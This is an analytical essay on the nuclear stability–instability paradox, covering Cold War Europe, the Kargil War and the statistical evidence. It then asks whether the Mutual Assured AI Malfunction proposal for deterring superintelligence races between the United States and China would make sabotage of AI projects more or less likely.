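# Mutual deterrence among AI powers and the stability–instability paradox

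## What is the stability–instability paradox, and does it hold for nuclear rivals?

The stability–instability paradox is a claim from nuclear strategy that when two rivals deter each other from all-out war, smaller conflicts between them become safer to start and so more likely. Some strategists now hope that states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One such scheme, proposed in 2025, is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If this kind of deterrence worked and the paradox applied to it, the same states would fight more in smaller ways. But scholars still disagree about whether the paradox holds even for nuclear rivals.

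Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or leave it worse off. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. When both sides have this capability, strategists call the condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, explains why Cold War planners came to want MAD. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack on its nuclear forces and prepared to strike at the first sign of one. Once neither could disarm the other, neither had a reason to rush to strike. This stability is narrow because it removes only one motive for war, the fear of being struck first.

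Limited conflict covers hostile acts below all-out war, from espionage and sabotage to small military strikes. Strategists rank hostile acts from mildest to most severe on an escalation ladder. The paradox is a claim about how the most severe step affects the milder ones.

### Snyder's argument

The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the more the hydrogen bomb reduced the chance of full-scale war, the more room it left for local aggression (Johnson, 2024, *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*). The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea in a 1965 essay, with Europe in mind.

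In Kurita's reconstruction, Western planners believed that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had the stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces. NATO therefore relied on the threat that the United States would answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland. Then the Soviet arsenal grew until the Soviets could absorb an American strike and reply in kind. Carrying out the threat would now be suicidal, which made it hard to believe. Each side's strategic weapons still deterred a strategic attack by the other, but no longer deterred much else. Below the nuclear level, the situation was roughly as it would have been without nuclear weapons, and the stronger army had the advantage. In Snyder's words, the more stable the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence". Those lower levels included the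 limited use of nuclear weapons as well as conventional war.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, restated the claim in 1984, arguing that the more firmly the military balance rules out all-out nuclear war, the less it does to prevent smaller conflicts. He accepted the logic but doubted how far real states could rely on it. Leaders lack perfect information and control, so a small provocation can cause enormous harm through a chain of events that nobody foresaw. Jervis compared the situation to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to create the same fear.

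The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur (2005, *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*) does not count this against the paradox, because the United States worked hard to escape it. Washington stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, placed tactical nuclear weapons where an invader would run into them, and planned limited nuclear strikes, all to raise the odds that a conventional attack would go nuclear. This is a fair defense, but it makes Cold War Europe a poor test, since an invasion would have confirmed the paradox and the lack of one can always be credited to these countermeasures.

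### A reliable cap or a shared risk

Snyder did not say exactly how nuclear stability leads to lower-level conflict. In a 2017 article on the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, Christopher Watterson distinguished two explanations that other scholars had tended to treat as one, and Johnson builds on this distinction.

Watterson calls one of them the red-line model. A state draws a red line when it says or implies that it will respond if another state crosses a certain threshold. Under MAD, both sides know that neither will escalate a dispute far enough to threaten the other's vital interests, because that would lead to nuclear war. Below that threshold, a state can arm rebels or seize a ridge with negligible risk of nuclear war, and strength on the ground decides who wins.

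In the brinkmanship model, the cap on escalation is never certain. No sane leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over a border district, so nobody believes an outright threat to do so. But a leader can credibly threaten to start a fight that might escalate out of control. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Both sides share the danger, and the one that can bear more of it wins concessions, so resolve matters more than conventional military strength.

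The red-line and brinkmanship models both predict limited conflict under MAD, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the red-line model, states fight small wars because they are confident that these will not escalate, while in the brinkmanship model they fight them because the rival cannot be confident that they will not escalate.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, puts the shared risk into a formula. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional fight, *n* the rate at which accident or misjudgment would turn the fight nuclear, and *α* a number that sets how quickly conventional wars end. Conventional fighting ends at the rate *α*/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is slow for even matches and fast for lopsided ones. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

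*n* / (*n* + *α*/[*p*(1 − *p*)]).

With the illustrative values *n* = 0.4 and *α* = 1, two evenly matched armies face about a 9% chance of nuclear war, which drops to about 3.5% if the defender has a 90% chance of winning. Schram assumes that longer wars are riskier, so states that do fight have a reason to finish quickly, and that can mean hitting harder. Schram concludes that a nuclear world should see fewer conflicts, some of them more aggressive, and describes this as qualified support for the paradox. The result depends on the assumption about long wars, and Schram leaves open the case where a heavy opening blow itself triggers escalation.

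### The Kargil War

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. According to Kapur, they took a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep along a 150-kilometer front near Kargil. India raised its strength in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 but, unlike in 1965, did not widen the war by attacking elsewhere along the border. More than 1,000 people died in battle before Pakistan withdrew in July under an arrangement the United States brokered.

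Under the red-line model, Pakistan's generals assumed that large-scale war was ruled out, so their land grab would not escalate. Under the brinkmanship model, they were using the possibility of a larger war to deter India from responding in full and to make foreign governments rush to mediate. Watterson concludes that the two models are mutually exclusive, because Pakistani planners cannot have both dismissed the risk of nuclear escalation and relied on it.

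Kapur's evidence suggests that Pakistan relied on the serious risk of a full-scale war going nuclear to protect its limited attacks from all-out Indian retaliation. In Cold War Europe, the power that might have wanted to move borders, the Soviet Union, also had the stronger army. In South Asia, Pakistan wanted to change the border but was the weaker side, with about 550,000 active troops against India's 1.17 million. If both governments had thought nuclear escalation very unlikely, India could have answered any incursion with full-scale war and expected to win, so a stable nuclear balance would have made Pakistan more careful.

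Kapur interviewed people close to the decisions. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began its large-scale support for the Kashmir insurgency around 1989, said senior officers believed India "could not resort to conventional war" because of Pakistan's deterrent. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that recognizing this had deterred India. These are recollections from 2004, and both speakers had an interest in how the policy looked, but India's conduct at the time fits their accounts.

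Kapur's argument holds only if the initial attack is unlikely to set off an immediate nuclear response, because otherwise nobody would dare to make it. The argument therefore requires both some stability at the bottom of the escalation ladder and some instability near the top.

This mechanism closely resembles brinkmanship, and part of the disagreement is over what to call it. Kapur reserves the name "stability–instability paradox" for the red-line version and concludes that the paradox does not explain South Asia. Šumit Ganguly, a leading scholar of the region, wrote that Kargil "conformed closely to the expectations" of the paradox, yet he attributed the effect to fear of nuclear escalation, which is Kapur's mechanism. Scholars also use "stability" in different senses. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which nuclear instability makes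 conventional war far less likely. This seems to contradict Kapur's finding because Trager uses "instability" to mean an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, while Kapur uses it to mean the chance that a conventional war turns nuclear. A state that has no hope of disarming its rival with a first strike can still resort to nuclear weapons when it is losing a conventional war.

A single mechanism may not explain all nuclear crises. Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort crises by the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how much leaders can control escalation. This gives four types, including "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship" crises, and they argue that different models fit different cases.

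### What the statistics show

A weakness of the case studies is that most concern the United States and the Soviet Union or India and Pakistan, pairs that attract attention because they clashed. Statistical studies instead compare many pairs of states (dyads) to test whether pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons behave differently from the rest.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that disputes and war were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply, but the paper also found evidence that nuclear weapons leave room for lower-level conflict. Rauchhaus took the last two findings together as support for the paradox.

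Earlier results implied that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, an implausibly large effect. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, traced the figure to a computational error. In their own analysis of data for 1945–2000, pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and showed no significant difference in low-level conflict. These results support neither the stability nor the instability that the paradox predicts. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict where only one side had nuclear weapons, and suggested that states expand their interests after acquiring them. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* disputes that finding because it depends on pooling very different pairs of states in one regression.

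In 2021, Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith used data for 1954–2010 to build synthetic counterfactuals, which are statistical estimates of how a pair of nuclear states would have behaved without the weapons. *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, describes their evidence for the paradox as mixed and weak at best.

These weak results don't settle the question, for two reasons. First, today's nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, most of which have little to fight about, so studies could easily miss a real effect. Second, the studies may have measured the wrong things. Trager points out that earlier work looked at whether states have nuclear weapons, while the paradox is about whether the balance between them is stable. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that the mixed results come from overlooking indirect conflict, in which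 rivals avoid fighting each other head-on. After adding a measure of it, they found nuclear pairs significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This is the best statistical support the paradox now has, but it comes from a single new study in a field where headline results have not held up well.

### South Asia in 2025, and the United States and China

India and Pakistan have continued to provide examples of the paradox. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists militarized crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war since 1998. In May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets inside Pakistan and Pakistan struck back. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* (2025) reports that the two armies exchanged heavy artillery fire along the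 border. A ceasefire followed within days.

Nuclear weapons cannot fully explain why India and Pakistan have avoided full-scale war but clashed repeatedly on a smaller scale, as the paradox predicts. Their last full-scale war ended in 1971, well before either had a usable bomb, and the Kashmir dispute is older still.

The change in India's behavior is more telling. In the cases Kapur studied, India refused to strike across the border. But Kapur also noticed that after Kargil some Indian leaders began to suspect that Pakistan was bluffing. The former defense minister George Fernandes reasoned that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons first, since India could survive the exchange and Pakistan might not. A stronger state that comes to think this way will feel freer to hit back, much as Snyder feared of the Soviet Union. The strikes of 2025 fit both that account and Schram's, in which states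 hit hard to keep a dangerous fight short, so they do not settle which model is right. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, goes further and argues from the conflicts of 2025 that nuclear deterrence creates a "strategic ceiling" under which intense conventional fighting can persist. Because this argument draws on conflicts that did break out, it has the same selection problem as the older case studies.

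For the United States and China, the paradox is still a forecast. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, conclude that the two are likelier to fight a limited conventional war in the seas of East Asia than the Cold War rivals were to fight one on land in Europe. This line of thought rests largely on geography. The National Interest's *Another Long Peace?* (2018) made an earlier version of the argument, that limited war in Europe was unlikely because it carried an extreme risk of becoming all-out war, while limited war in East Asia is likelier because it probably would not escalate that far. This red-line reasoning depends on escalation staying below a limit. Hiim and Tunsjø allow that a limited conventional war there may escalate to a limited nuclear one. Johnson, who uses fictional scenarios of a Taiwan crisis to show how such a war could slip out of control,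 calls the limit illusory.

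## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and would it deter anyone?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They modeled the name on MAD and hoped MAIM would similarly deter any great power from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Critics at several research institutes responded within months, and Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to them that September.

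### The argument for MAIM

Suppose one state is about to build a superintelligence. If its engineers lose control of the system, every state is in danger. If they keep control, their government may soon have weapons that no other state can match, perhaps including a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Either way, other states have reason to fear for their survival. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

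The United States and China are close in AI, so it is not obvious that either could get so far ahead. Under the proposal, one could do so through intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined AI doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

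Large AI projects are also easy to disable, at least for now. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too big and hot to bury easily. Most labs guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all this would take time and effort that a lab racing its rivals would rather spend on research.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that MAIM is the default, because states that fear a rival's AI project and can sabotage it will threaten to do so even without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja add that spying on foreign AI work and preparing to disrupt it are already ordinary duties of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments preserve this arrangement and make it safer, but a reader can accept its prediction without accepting that recommendation.

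A "maiming attack" is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, sets out the escalation ladder. It runs from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities to broader hostilities that threaten more than AI. Starting with a milder step gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that step is enough.

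The paper recommends several measures to keep all this from getting out of hand:

- Rivals should agree on the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- They should build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They should improve their cyber options, so that they do not have to choose between missiles and doing nothing.
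- They should accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely runs a consumer chatbot.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, which in effect means each side agrees to stay vulnerable.

MAD deters through retaliation. Under MAIM, a rival disables the project before it is finished, so deterrence doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Strategists would more often call it a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects the target to be much stronger later. The 2025 paper itself used the phrase "preventive sabotage".

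Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this inverts the logic of MAD. Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Mazarr grants that both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons to escape this condition, but says their leaders always recognized that a large nuclear strike would be futile. MAIM instead makes striking first the enforcement mechanism, so it keeps the incentive to strike early and is meant to manage it.

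### Whether sabotage would deter a determined state

Mazarr and his colleagues at the research institute RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a more basic problem in an earlier essay, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or defies the threat and gets hit, so it may as well carry on and hope its program survives.

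A little arithmetic shows how demanding this makes the scheme. Let *V* be the value of getting superintelligence first, *c* the cost of the project, and *q* the chance that sabotage stops it. If a maiming attack destroys the project and does nothing else, racing pays whenever

(1 − *q*)*V* > *c*.

If a country stands to gain 100 times as much as it could lose by racing, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to make racing a bad bet. Real leaders may be more cautious than this calculation assumes, and may also fear losing control of what they build. But an enormous prize is part of the MAIM argument itself, and the bigger the prize, the more reliable the sabotage has to be.

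Mutual Assured AI Malfunction probably would not be a very reliable deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that developers can rebuild data centers or move their training elsewhere. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI work, and both continued at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small.

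The threat therefore has to include something worse than losing the project. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor worse off even if the action succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while the attacks that spread beyond AI, at the top of the MAIM ladder, are punishment. Abecassis argues that MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

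It is also hard to believe that a state would carry out the harsher threats. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the United States would deter them from attacking its AI projects.

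Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing despite the threat. The threat could steer that state away from the riskiest methods, especially recursion. Defending against sabotage would take resources away from its research. And if it ignored every warning and hardened its project, other states would know how determined it was and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would go that far.

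This is a decent case for using sabotage to slow an AI project, which is less than the original paper's aim. The "sober next steps" are the weak part because, by that stage, the project is hardened and the milder attacks have failed, leaving only options close to war.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a victim might not know who had attacked it. The reply is mostly right: a state can fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out, and MAIM does not require anyone to retaliate against the correct country. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to be used to warn a state that it has crossed a line. A government that cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary technical failure will miss the warning, and this is more likely the quieter the attack is.

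### Where the red line is and who can see it

MAIM's main red line is intelligence recursion, which Abecassis thinks is too late. Once AI systems can do research on their own, only a short step separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage, and a rival would have to notice and respond before a state takes it. There may also be no clear moment when a state crosses the line. Developers improve AI research tools gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible, is also difficult, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

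Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there would be time to act, since most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The example supports their point about vagueness, but it also weakens the case for MAIM. If a vague American threat deters rivals from major cyberattacks on the United States, it may also deter them from the maiming attacks that MAIM depends on.

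Recent evidence gives a sense of what watching for recursion would be like. METR, which evaluates AI models, got access to internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

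Hendrycks and Khoja define recursion as *fully* autonomous research, as distinct from AI-assisted research, so such a doubling does not meet their definition. But it is the kind of gradual approach Abecassis described. If the speed-up grew to three times and then five, with people doing a little less of the work each month, it would be hard to say when a rival should act. On the other hand, the change has been slow enough for an outside group to measure as it happened, which gives some support to the view that states would get a warning.

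Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the estimate. A foreign government would have to make the same judgment without being invited to review the evidence, and then decide whether to attack based on that judgment. The redaction also points to a problem with inspections, because the evidence that would best reassure a rival may also help that rival catch up.

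In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point about espionage. Spying good enough to monitor a rival's progress is also good enough to steal its methods, and the rival has no way to tell which is going on. Arnold has three other worries:

- Chips, computing power and data centers are easier to watch than new algorithms, which may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had built relatively cheaply.
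- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it.
- Development takes place at many labs and sites, and the agencies would have to cover them all.

Because of these problems, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing program and order an attack on a project that does not exist, or they might miss a real breakthrough. Missing one could be fatal, so a nervous government would lean toward attacking. Its rival would know this and have a reason to attack first. The RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

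Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say it applies to any race to superintelligence. Governments would be frightened and badly informed with or without MAIM, and MAIM at least offers them talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a prediction but a weaker one of MAIM as a recommendation, because some of the proposed measures make the situation worse if deterrence fails. Better sabotage tools and more vulnerable targets make an attack easier to carry out, including one based on a mistake.

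Inspections would help with nearly every objection so far, but Abecassis considers the plan for getting them circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspect AI project, which Abecassis calls unprecedented and which looks a lot like blackmail. Abecassis would instead draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can see. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

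### Putting a number on it

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the prediction into three claims and assigns each a probability. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and China is the potential saboteur, though Russia might have even more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to work, China has to expect that it would be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney gives this condition a 70% chance of holding. Chinese intelligence follows American AI closely, but many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralize every Chinese nuclear weapon.

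If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that it would attack and set American AI back by at least six months. China would have a strong reason to act, because no American promise could bind the United States once it was dominant. But China may fear escalation, or believe that it can stay close behind by copying or stealing American models.

Finally, the United States has to back down rather than risk a world war, and the estimated probability of that is also 60%. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might offer to slow down too. But Washington could think China was bluffing, or hawks could win the argument by calling a settlement surrender.

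Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, which Delaney takes as roughly a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

The 25% figure is the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States then backs down. By Delaney's definition, however, the six-month delay has already happened once China attacks successfully, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The difference, about 17%, is the chance that the attacks do real damage and the United States refuses to yield, which is the most dangerous outcome.

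The estimate also mostly covers sabotage that takes place. Delaney notes that the United States might decide not to race, or not to race visibly, because it expects sabotage. That would be deterrence in the usual sense, but Delaney does not estimate it separately.

The 25% is too sensitive to its inputs to rely on heavily. Raising each probability by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The exercise is more useful for finding where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks China can always stay a few months behind will reject the second claim, however frightening superintelligence is.

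### Restraint and verification

Some critics would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, while dispersing and hardening their own systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which hardening is a provocation.

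Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country a decisive advantage. If that is wrong, a well-protected American project is what China would have most reason to fear. METR's finding does not settle the question, because although progress at one leading lab has sped up considerably, a doubling of its pace is still far from a sudden leap.

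Others think that states might hold back without threats of sabotage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

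Whether verification is enough to secure a halt depends on what a government would do if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. If it would stop too, because it fears losing control of superintelligence more than it wants the advantages of having it, the situation is what game theorists call a stag hunt. The government then needs only assurance, which good verification could provide. If it would instead try to pull ahead, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and verification alone is not enough. Cheating must also be deterred, and Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the threat of sabotage serves this purpose. In their view, wary rivals will accept a halt only if they can detect violations and stop them.

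Both cases need verification, and people disagree about how feasible it is. Martin and Kelly argue in their second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, that states can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Hendrycks and Khoja say that work on confirming where chips are and on AI-assisted inspections of data centers is early but promising. Wildeford and Delaney think the problem is much harder than nuclear arms control.

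In early 1963, the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive nuclear test ban came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty they signed that August let underground testing continue because neither side could reliably verify those tests from a distance. An AI agreement would be even harder to verify, since the same data center can serve customers one week and run automated AI research the next.

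## Would stable deterrence encourage sabotage and limited clashes over AI?

Few people who write about AI and deterrence mention the stability–instability paradox, and almost nobody has applied it to attacks on AI projects. Johnson uses it to study wars that nuclear powers fight with AI, and Lindsay and Gartzke apply it to cyber conflict in *Coercion through Cyberspace*. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mentions it once, in a list of Cold War ideas that should still help policymakers think about AI. In the main texts for and against MAIM, writers debate whether attacks would stay limited and whether the victim would retaliate. Both questions are part of the paradox, but the texts do not name it.

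One exception is an online post from March 2025, written within days of the MAIM proposal, which mentions the paradox in passing. It mainly argues that the prize for reaching superintelligence may be so large, even infinite, that racing beats restraint, a problem it calls the "Jackpot Jinx". The post concludes that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. But if racing is always the best choice, then both sides racing is an equilibrium, though a bad one. Assuming an infinite prize also settles the question in advance, because no finite threat could outweigh it. And if nothing can deter states from racing, the paradox does not arise, because it requires stable deterrence at the highest level of escalation.

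### Where the stability would come from

In the AI case, the stable limit could be ordinary nuclear deterrence or MAIM. Sabotage could also be how rivals enforce MAIM, rather than something that happens beneath a stable limit.

If nuclear deterrence limits how far a conflict can escalate, the United States and China would feel free to sabotage each other's AI projects, because neither would expect the other to start a nuclear war over a data center. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* without naming the paradox. They think a rival might attack American AI infrastructure, believing it could keep the war limited. They add that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response.

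Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would let its owner overcome a rival's nuclear forces. This creates a tension in their argument, since the attacker relies on nuclear deterrence now but attacks because it expects to lose that protection. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence would have this effect. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that differ on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. The Modern War Institute expects AI to speed up the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, and says it could help the hiders as much as the finders.

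The stability–instability paradox applies most clearly when leaders believe that their nuclear forces will survive. They then have less reason to fear a rival's AI project, but they may still want to slow the rival down, and they can do so while expecting nuclear deterrence to keep limiting escalation.

If MAIM deterred every state from beginning an intelligence recursion, the rivalry would shift to things that MAIM does not punish, such as espionage, theft of models and minor sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect something like this in *Against racing to AGI*. They think states under such a regime would want AI systems that police their rivals and push back "using any means that do not threaten escalation". They also expect algorithms and chips to keep improving, which would leave plenty worth stealing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a regime is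 stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work, so the regime also depends on espionage.

The nuclear analogy is weak here, though. MAD makes small attacks safer for the attacker because the victim is afraid to hit back hard. MAIM only keeps the victim from answering theft by racing to superintelligence. The victim can still respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or even missiles. MAIM could therefore push competition into spying and theft without making either safer, and the stability–instability paradox wouldn't explain that shift.

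In the stability–instability paradox, limited conflict is a side effect of deterrence, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat sabotage as the means of enforcing it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* draws the policy implication that if sabotage is both inevitable and stabilizing, a government should prepare to do it well.

If MAIM worked perfectly, every state would believe the threat of maiming attacks and none would have to carry it out. An attack would mean that deterrence had failed or that someone was testing it. The stability–instability paradox instead predicts that attacks become more common as deterrence at the highest levels of escalation becomes more stable.

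### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how the paradox differs from preventive attack. The numbers are invented. Suppose a state attacks a rival's AI project whenever

*G* > *r* + *p* × *C*,

where *G* is the gain from the attack, *r* is the cost of the retaliation it expects, *p* is the chance that the attack leads to a catastrophe such as nuclear war, and *C* is the cost of that catastrophe.

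Suppose *G* = 10, *r* = 2 and *C* = 1,000. The state attacks if *p* is below 0.8%, because the expected loss is then less than *G*. If *p* is 2%, the expected loss is 2 + 20 = 22, so the state holds back. If *p* is 0.5%, the expected loss is 2 + 5 = 7, so it attacks.

In this example of the paradox, each attack is now safer than it would have been, but the year as a whole is more dangerous. If the state carries out ten such attacks and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. When *p* was 2%, the state did not attack, so it ran no risk of this kind.

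If *G* rises to 500 because the attacker believes that a rival with superintelligence would dominate it permanently, it attacks at any *p* below 49.8%. Cutting the risk of nuclear war from 2% to 0.5% then makes no difference to its decision. This is the logic of preventive attack, in which a state accepts a large danger because waiting looks worse, rather than attacking because the danger is small, as it does under the paradox.

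The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents an extreme version of the high-stakes case, arguing that mutual assured destruction no longer deters in a winner-takes-all race. This is too strong as a general claim, because in the example even a gain of 500 does not justify an attack that is more likely than not to end in catastrophe. The claim also assumes that leaders believe the prize is real. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

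But they also think this restraint could break down. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. In the example, *G* would start small and then jump.

### Whether MAIM's safeguards make sabotage cheaper

Most measures that MAIM's proponents recommend would also make a limited attack more attractive. An agreed escalation ladder lowers *p* by preventing misunderstandings, and remote data centers lower *r* because an attack that kills nobody causes less anger. Better cyber tools and poorly protected targets raise the expected gain from an attack.

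Near the threshold, a small change can reverse a state's decision. At *p* = 0.9%, the state in the example holds back because 2 + 9 is more than 10. If moving data centers away from cities reduced *r* from 2 to 0.5, the sum would fall to 9.5 and the state would attack.

Inspections can remove a reason to attack. They could also show a rival exactly what to hit, but a government that no longer fears a project gains less by destroying it.

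Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the impulse to sabotage exists anyway and that the right measures would redirect it into deterrence. This is a good answer if low-risk attacks replace high-risk ones. In the example, ten attacks at 0.5% each carry about the same total risk as one attack at 4.9%. Making sabotage less risky therefore reduces the overall danger if it leads to fewer than ten 0.5% attacks for each 4.9% attack it prevents, but nobody knows the real ratio.

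Whether stable deterrence would encourage sabotage and limited clashes probably depends on why states attack. A government terrified of a rival's superintelligence will act whether or not it has a mild option, so giving it one is useful. But a government that wants to slow a competitor may act only because sabotage is easy and carries little risk.

### Reasons to expect more sabotage

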